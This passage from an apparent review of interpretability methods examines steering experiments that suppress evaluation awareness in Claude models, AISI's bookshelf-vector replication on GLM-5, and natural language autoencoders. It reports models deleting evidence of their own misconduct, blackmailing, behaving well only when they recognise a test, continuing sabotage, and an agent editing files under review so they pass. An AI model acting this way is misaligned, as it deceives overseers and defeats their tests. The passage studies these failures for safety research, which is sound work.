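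This is strong evidence against the claim that these models recognise interventions on their activations as interventions. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general because, as Singh and colleagues note, a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Conversely, they describe a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. It would detect interventions reliably, but nobody would call that introspection.

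Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. On their reading of Lindsey's conditions, noticing an internal change counts if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Lederman and Mahowald also use the word "introspection", and compare their models to people who sense that something has affected them and then invent an explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest "intervention reporting" for what they measured. That is the safest term because it describes what the models do without implying how.

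Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to how a model might use this ability. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations for the text before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have the same effect, so Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations.

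*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends concept injection to six models that also process images. It scores separately whether a model detects the injection, whether it names the concept, and whether it wrongly claims to see the concept in the picture. A single success rate would not show which of these went wrong.

The answer matters for pre-release safety tests, because developers use steering in them and a model that detects it may behave differently. It would also affect how much people should trust a model's account of itself. For now, a "yes" from one of the models with public weights at best indicates that something is unusual, and the concept the model names may well be wrong.

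It is not known whether the same is true of Claude. Lindsey's paper reports answer rates for the control questions, not changes in logits, and researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into Claude's activations. So only Anthropic can run the matching test on Claude Opus 4.1. It would ask the model about oceans while injecting either the concept of oceans or an unrelated one, then compare the changes in logits with those on factual questions. If Claude said yes much more readily when the concepts matched, it would differ from all 14 public models.

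## 2025 to 2026: Internal evidence in the safety reports of released models

Anthropic already steers its own models in its pre-release tests and publishes some of the results. Many of these tests give a model an opportunity to do something unethical, and the researchers count how often it does. A count of zero could mean that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test, perhaps without saying so. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic reverses concept injection by subtracting vectors that seem to represent evaluation awareness, then counts again.

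A misread steering result, like a misread probe, could distort a release decision in either direction. The company may delay a sound model if the subtraction causes misbehaviour for an unrelated reason, or trust good behaviour too much if the model still recognises the test without saying so.

### Subtracting the test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes such an experiment. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For the Testing vs. Conversation vector, one prompt described the Assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as an AI talking with a user. The vector was the model's activations for the first prompt minus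 those for the second. The researchers then subtracted one vector at a time, scaled to a chosen strength, from the activations at every token.

The main test had 100 prompts. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of prompts. Most of the vectors caused misbehavior on 1–5% of prompts or on none.

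In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan would soon expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused. With Testing vs. Conversation subtracted, it went through its routine tasks and deleted the evidence. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that it refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model did not reason aloud about the deletion, as unsteered models usually do when they misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired its reasoning.

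As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE features. These reduced talk of tests less than the other features did and caused no misaligned actions. If each was tested on all 100 prompts, there were about 1,000 runs without misbehaviour, so chance cannot explain a misbehaviour rate of 8 or 9 in 100. But ten features is a small sample. If one irrelevant feature in ten could cause misbehaviour, ten random picks would still miss all such features 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

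The control also fits the four prompt-based vectors less well because the researchers did not scale them to a common length, so a larger effect might partly reflect stronger steering. They also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results at a favourable strength, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

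The effect of steering varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model's answers always mentioned a test and never included misaligned actions, while steering led to misaligned actions on one or a few prompts. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero with steering. Only 10% of the unsteered answers there had mentioned a test, so there may have been less awareness to suppress. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final one.

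Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also concluded that the model had improved for other reasons, because even under the most effective steering it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11% of the 100 prompts). Anthropic could not rule out that its vectors mixed evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, but considered this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour.

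Alternatively, the vectors may lower suspicion in general. A model that no longer detects fake content may also miss a dishonest request. Anthropic repeated the experiment in automated audits, in which another model improvises situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" in these audits increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Across the audits, the steered model complied more with harmful instructions and was easier to lead, but it did not pursue harmful goals of its own. A general loss of suspicion would explain these results about as well as a loss of evaluation awareness.

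### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also looked for SAE features that became more active during training. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the feature with the second-largest increase was labelled "Narrative storytelling prose". The model might increasingly have treated the scenario as a low-stakes story, but Anthropic called the trend's significance unclear and left the anomaly unexplained.

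Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's warning against reading this as a simple improvement. Other evidence suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The same problem affects the steering experiments. Researchers judge whether a vector has suppressed evaluation awareness partly by how often the model mentions tests, and a model could stop mentioning them while still recognising them.

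Anthropic reported that steering Opus 4.6 with one vector, Testing vs. Conversation, moderately increased its misbehaviour in automated audits. According to the passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread, the steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three vectors, based on recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting each one from an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits, though it remained less common than in unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, which again fits a loss of suspicion. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored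 above 4 out of 10.

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to behaviour observed in recent cybersecurity evaluation incidents, not to the steering results.

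### A book on the top shelf

The most serious challenge to the steering experiments came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 its Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights, and published the results on LessWrong. The team used a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. It steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had for Opus 4.6, and monitored scores on mathematics and tool use to check that the model still worked properly.

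The team also built control vectors from sentences that had nothing to do with tests or ethics. One came from a pair of sentences that differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the bottom or top shelf. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the post, this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one built from descriptions of evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it and often made the model say that it was in a test.

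General damage to the model could not easily explain this, because damage should have similar effects whichever direction the researchers steer. The shelf vector evidently overlaps with something that affects both blackmail and talk of tests, but nobody has identified it. The effects were also irregular. They did not always grow with steering strength, and one vector reduced both talk of tests and misbehaviour in the answers that did not mention a test.

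An unrelated sentence pair is a much stricter control than a random direction. As in the tests of SAE errors, a random direction falls mostly in dimensions that the model hardly uses. The difference between two real sentences lies in dimensions that the model uses to process language, so it can disturb the model far more than a random vector of the same length.

| Control | What it shares with the targeted vector | Explanation it tests |
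|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Its length | Any push this strong causes misbehaviour |
| Random SAE feature | Its length, and a direction learned from real activations | Pushing along any learned feature causes misbehaviour |
| Unrelated sentence pair | The way researchers built it | Any difference between two sentences causes misbehaviour |

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows how much the effects of random and meaningful directions can differ. In its experiments, steering changed how models described their own appetite for risk. Removing twelve directions associated with shared habits of responding almost eliminated this effect, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it.

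Steering with a vector can also have effects that the vector's label doesn't suggest. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering with vectors for traits such as openness and hallucination, which are not explicitly about refusing requests, could still interfere with models' safety training. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector built from the difference between grading by a script and grading by a person. Steering towards the script made the model's answers less agreeable and more Machiavellian, although the contrast did not involve personality.

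These results do not show that Anthropic's original effect was an artifact. The AISI team believes the experiments on Claude are probably detecting real evaluation gaming, meaning behaviour that depends on recognising a test, but that more work is needed to be confident. That seems right. Anthropic's ten random features adequately tested whether any strong push causes misbehaviour, but were a weaker test of whether any sentence contrast does.

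For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the stricter control. The vectors it called random came from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Their effects were modest or not statistically significant, which partly answers the objection for that model. The result may differ from GLM-5's because of the model, the steering strength or the test. Blackmail is a yes-or-no outcome, so a small effect can reverse it when the model is close to the threshold, whereas Anthropic averaged scores over many kinds of audit.

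The number of control vectors also matters. A targeted vector that is no different from n unrelated ones will still have the largest effect with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 25% with three controls and 5% with 19. Anthropic says only that it used "several" controls for Mythos Preview.

Researchers can also test steering on a model whose behaviour in normal use they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write a certain kind of code annotation during evaluations but not in normal use. A steering vector made the model act during an evaluation as it would in normal use, so steering can reveal behaviour that depends on recognising a test. But a harmless coding habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to uncover than anything a model acquires in ordinary training.

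### Russian replies to English prompts

Anthropic also tries to read evaluation awareness directly from activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes an activation h in words, and the reconstructor has to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared error:

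‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, which anyone can read, and not for claims about what the model was thinking.

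The tool's most convincing success began with an anomaly in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word was probably not the trigger, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker.

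In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the NLA mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

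This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the explanation predicted something outside the model that the researchers could look for. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be an even better test. A researcher might also have found those examples without an NLA by searching for English prompts with Russian answers, but the descriptions gave a reason to suspect translated prompts in particular.

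Another case shows how easily someone could misread such descriptions. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how SAE features contribute to an answer, supported the simpler explanation that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mainly on that result.

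Evaluation awareness is harder to verify because there is no training file or sum to check. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 refused without mentioning a test, while an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. Because one description is enough, a grader that wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, would mistakenly count about 39% of transcripts as aware.

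The comparison with ordinary use is more informative because the same rule applies to both tests and real conversations. The NLAs detected awareness more often in the tests, though less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Awareness also changed as expected when researchers steered the model with evaluation vectors, but that check depends on the vectors working as intended, which the GLM-5 result puts in doubt.

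Anthropic used the same tool on Mythos Preview. About 7.6% of turns in the audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, compared with roughly 0.3% of 2,700 turns from internal coding use. Anthropic noted that false detections might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the NLA's results. The report presents four examples that both methods flagged, but unrelated methods would also overlap by chance. If one flagged 5% of turns and the other 7.6%, both would flag about 4 turns in 1,000.

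### Reading activations or reading the transcript

An NLA description can seem revealing even when it adds nothing to what a careful reader would infer from the conversation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools add and reported a negative result. The result is more persuasive because three of the four researchers had also helped develop NLAs.

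CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is a system that looks for unexpected behaviour and tests what causes it. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags anything odd. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one example, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If that is correct, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

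These experiments provided questions with known answers. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the original transcript and one proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also consult the activations up to five times, using an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

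Predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after several attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. With 30 responses, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which could hide small differences between predictors but would not bias the comparison toward the transcript.

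The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, the NLA's output indicated that the model was probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never included a causal link between them.

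Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test differs from how Anthropic uses these tools. Most of the behaviours in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes. System cards discuss more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the activations may represent more clearly. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than average. In the case of the Russian replies, for example, the early references to Russian were not visible in the transcript and led to a search of the training data.

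Still, many statements in system cards imply a cause. If Anthropic says that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive unless an experiment supports them. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers usually cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

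### What outsiders can check

Because Claude's weights are closed, other researchers cannot subtract Anthropic's vectors, try the shelf sentences on Claude or train an NLA on its activations. Outside testing mostly concerns behaviour. UK AISI tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios, in collaboration with Anthropic. In later tests, it found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way 7% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Growing evaluation awareness makes these numbers harder to interpret, as well as Anthropic's own counts.

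An outside evaluator can also find behavioural evidence insufficient. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that one evaluator, Apollo, concluded it could not learn much about Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments. One guess in the thread is that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

Researchers outside the labs can test these methods on open models. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys several open models in similar scenarios and reports that most almost never mention being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished NLAs for popular open models, so others can now check for false descriptions.

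Such work can show that a method is unreliable in general, as the GLM-5 replication did for the assumption that unrelated sentence pairs are neutral, but not whether a particular result on Claude is correct. Outsiders can test some causal claims about Claude without access to its weights by editing a prompt and sampling new answers, which is how CHIVE gets its known answers. They could not have confirmed the cause of the Russian replies, because that required both an unreleased version of Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's training data.

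## Norms proposed since 2020 and what they would have caught

Outsiders cannot rerun most of what a developer reports about its own model, so catching mistakes depends heavily on what researchers check before they publish. Even with open models, many mistakes lasted until another team ran one more comparison. Since 2020, several groups have proposed rules that would make such comparisons routine. Applying the rules to past cases makes them look somewhat more effective than they are, because researchers now know which comparison mattered.

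### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field trusted pictures and labels because they felt right. They asked researchers to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and to say what they would expect to see if it were false.

Their example concerns neurons that respond to a single feature, such as curves. Nobody can test the claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network. The claim that they exist is testable but uninformative, because some would turn up by chance. A better hypothesis is that removing them lowers accuracy. The best version predicts that removing curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for the neurons that respond most selectively. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network spreads curves over many neurons, in which case removing a direction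 that combines them should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

Predictions of this kind have failed before. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron that seemed to detect whether a review was positive, but the network still judged sentiment almost as well after other researchers removed it. In their own experiments, they penalized selective neurons during training, and the networks performed about as well or better.

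This rule would have caught the faulty labels for BERT neurons, which failed to predict the top sentences in another collection. It would have helped less with CCS, which searches for truth without labeled examples. Burns and colleagues tested whether misleading prompts would fool their probe, and the prompts mostly did not. The probe's problems came from rival features that the researchers had considered unlikely.

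One objection is that many discoveries, such as glitch tokens, start without a hypothesis. Morcos and Leavitt accept that intuition comes first and ask only that researchers then test it. But they do not ask researchers to register predictions before running the experiment, so a reader may be unable to tell a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards.

The field has been slow to meet this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict behaviour. None meets all three criteria, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

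### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that an explanation, like an opinion poll result, should come with a margin of error. It distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong. The last column gives an example of each.

| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or arises by chance among many tests | SAE dictionaries that differ between seeds |
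| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Linear probes for black and white Othello discs |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 85 circuits for XOR |
| Mismatch | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | Causal tracing as a guide to where to edit a fact |

Standard statistics can deal with the first problem, and null controls with much of the last. For a null control on random networks, the paper suggests calculating

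p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The controls take little compute because they don't require retraining the model under study.

Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can change the conclusion considerably. In one experiment, probes were trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. A layer that fails this comparison may still contain the information, since even a random network passes on which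 words a sentence contains.

Another experiment used a probe to look for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M. The embeddings, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The model seems to compute something about location, but far less than the probe's raw score suggests.

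*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the random-network test a low bar. A result can depend on training and still be misread, as with heat maps. CCS would almost certainly have passed, because a random network has not learned which statements are true, but the CCS probes could still have followed Alice's opinion.

The test also doesn't help when several explanations fit. The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the output stays correct, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. By the same test, so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. Further experiments can rule out both. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which would not happen if B alone determined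 the output. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish between the rival explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that survives testing instead of picking one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 show how easily a researcher could miss a second pathway.

The paper argues that most of the fixes so far, such as control tasks for probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one case at a time. This is its answer to researchers who would blame these faults on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. The answer seems right, but it is less clear that researchers need the paper's formal framework to apply the remedies, and the paper itself says that they need not use the notation.

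In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter control for circuits, in which researchers compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing the same number of random components, and check that unrelated abilities survive. *The Story is Not the Science* describes a study by an AI agent that would have failed this comparison, because removing its proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

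### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) take their proposal from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who joined it were not already more employable. That they were not is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the data to support a causal claim. Activation patching also has identification assumptions, including that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway.

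Lin and Liu want a paper's abstract to state whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also want a numbered section listing the assumptions. Researchers should test each important assumption, show how the result changes if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

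Their audit of ten well-known papers found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without explaining why the score supported it. Three more did so in part. The other two, both about how such methods fail, distinguished the score from the causal claim.

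The audit is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and one person coded them. They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those papers, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state assumptions unclearly, though an unclear coding scheme would have the same effect.

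They are also a little unfair to their main example, the work by Wang and colleagues on the name-picking circuit in GPT-2. They fault it for not stating that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, but Wang and colleagues had tested this and reported that the circuit did not.

The rule would have helped with fact editing. If Meng and colleagues had written down the assumption that an edit works best where the fact is stored, the natural next step would have been to test it by editing somewhere else, as Hase and colleagues did the following year. But researchers can only list assumptions they are aware of, and few would have thought to list the assumption that a sentence about a bookshelf has no bearing on blackmail.

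Lin and Liu anticipate the complaint that such sections will become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions from empty ones. A bigger loophole is that the rule applies only to causal language, so researchers can avoid it by describing a result more vaguely, and readers may still draw the causal conclusion.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also shortened to *Position*, offer a quicker check that does not depend on the wording. They sort evidence into three levels, and evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. For example, if a probe predicts when a model will refuse, the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be *the* refusal mechanism. A claim that a different activation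 would have made the model refuse one particular prompt needs still stronger evidence.

### Checking by running the code

Reviewers usually judge a paper by its text, and few have time to run the code. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science*. The paper introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data.

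A test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating published work and half studying open questions, and humans had written the other ten. Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 further issues. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, while versions that could not see or could not run the code agreed on only about 45%.

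Some of the failures were obvious. In one replication of the name-picking study, an AI concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human-written project reported tests of an attack but included no code for them.

The 51 extra issues should be treated with some caution. The experts were three of the paper's own researchers, and each project had only one checker. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. If each run wrongly flagged an item 5% of the time, independently, the combined result would wrongly flag it about 14% of the time. The experts rated the system's reports above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one run. In early trials, the system sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

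Rerunning the code would have caught few of the errors in the best-known cases. The code for the failed heat maps worked, and anyone who reran it would have got the same maps. Saxe and colleagues also saw the two phases of training again when they used the original code. A checker of this kind might have noticed the miscounted weights in *BERT Busters*. Its tests on new models and data could catch more, though the experts thought some of them were too shallow.

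#### Replication as an exam for machines

Developers also use replication to test AI systems that do interpretability research, as *Mechanist* does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that replication is a poor test of such systems.

One study built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. The agent had to work out by experiment what each component did, and another model compared its answers with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but three problems made its score hard to interpret.

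Sometimes the published answer was doubtful. Other researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks.

The score also did not measure how the agent reached its answer. A simpler version of the agent, which received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments, scored about as well.

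When asked directly, Claude could list from memory the heads in the name-picking circuit and their roles. This was easy to overlook because it never said that it recognised the task while analysing the heads, its answers still contained mistakes, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, although one from the simpler version used the published label "name mover". To test how much the agent relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the results. Performance fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. Memory therefore cannot explain everything, but it may explain how the agent coped with less noise. Withholding a paper from a system would not remove what its language model may remember of it.

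Haklay and colleagues suggest an alternative test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published ones between 0.02 and 0.21. The published groupings are clearly better than chance, but their scores are low. Either the groupings or the test is rough, and Haklay and colleagues call the test only a proof of concept.

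### Judging by usefulness

Another response is to judge an explanation more by whether it is useful than by whether it is true. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction in 2025, the same year it deprioritized sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues describe this "pragmatic interpretability" as working towards measurable proxy tasks instead of pursuing understanding of models for its own sake.

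Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand is unlikely to capture a terabyte-sized model. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in the activations and work down only as far as necessary.

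Some evidence supports a top-down approach. Even the best explanation of a single head in GPT-2 small covers only about three quarters of its behaviour. But top-down results can also be misread. When researchers used steering vectors, a top-down method, the bookshelf vector affected blackmail about as much as the vector meant to represent testing.

Judging by usefulness would have exposed the weakness of SAEs sooner, since simple probes and prompts were available for comparison from the start. It would also have stopped many people from arguing about fact storage, because ROME's edits worked. But the explanation for their success was wrong, and judging by usefulness would not have revealed that. Someone who relied on that explanation to remove dangerous knowledge might have left copies elsewhere in the model.

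*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness needs null controls as much as any other test. The failed SAE that nearly matched a working one on causal editing shows why. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that success on a proxy task is weak evidence of success under new conditions unless someone can explain why it should carry over. This is the main difficulty for safety, because a lie detector can be scored only on lies that people already know about.

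### Reporting anomalies early

Many useful results, such as failed replications and small corrections, never become papers. Researchers post them on forums, in chat groups or on social media, where others may never find them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a shared platform for such results, where people could comment on a claim or add an experiment at any time after publication. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others and warn readers when a supporting result is refuted.

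One study matched Gemma 2's features across layers, and such a record could have alerted its readers to the shared random seed that Paulo and Belrose noticed later.

Getting people to take part is difficult. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking someone else's work takes time and brings little prestige. They hope that public review portfolios and credit for partial results will attract people, but their platform has no users yet. They also point to Second Look Research, which aims to publish open replications of interpretability and safety studies. Paying people to replicate studies seems more likely to work than relying on volunteers.

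Proponents of reporting standards say the rules should be minimal and open to revision, in response to the objection that standards would stifle a young field. Other fields already have such rules. For example, biologists who measure gene activity have had a list of minimum details to report since 2001.

Some interpretability researchers already publish more openly. Anthropic's team often releases informal notes, and *Toy Models of Superposition* was published with comments and replications from invited outside researchers, so readers could see that others had obtained the same results. For closed models, the most valuable form of outside replication would be a joint one, in which an outside group chooses the controls and the developer runs them.

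Whether researchers should publish an anomaly before they can explain it depends on what they say about it. When Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors did surprising damage, he said that he did not know why, and Lee and Heimersheim traced much of the effect to the random baseline within the year. Rumbelow and Watkins published their glitch tokens less than a year before OpenAI withdrew the models. If they had waited for a full explanation, nobody else could have tested those models.

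The compression phase did more harm because it came with a theory of why deep learning works, and several groups spent years on the dispute. Heat maps spread even further. Morcos and Leavitt cite nine studies that used them in medical imaging, where a misleading map could affect a patient.

These cases favour publishing an observation early, with the data and code, and taking more time over the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules, which is reasonable as long as other researchers run the missing controls before building on the result.

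### What psychology and neuroscience changed

Both fields went through this earlier, and their experience is only partly encouraging. In brain scanning, correcting for the number of tests solved one problem but left others. A study of a dead salmon drew attention to uncorrected tests in 2009. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a 2016 study still found too many false positives from procedures built into standard software. A 2020 study showed that research groups could reach different conclusions from the same scans and the same question.

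Psychologists responded to their replication crisis with larger samples and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal accepts a study based on its plan, whatever the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of registered reports.

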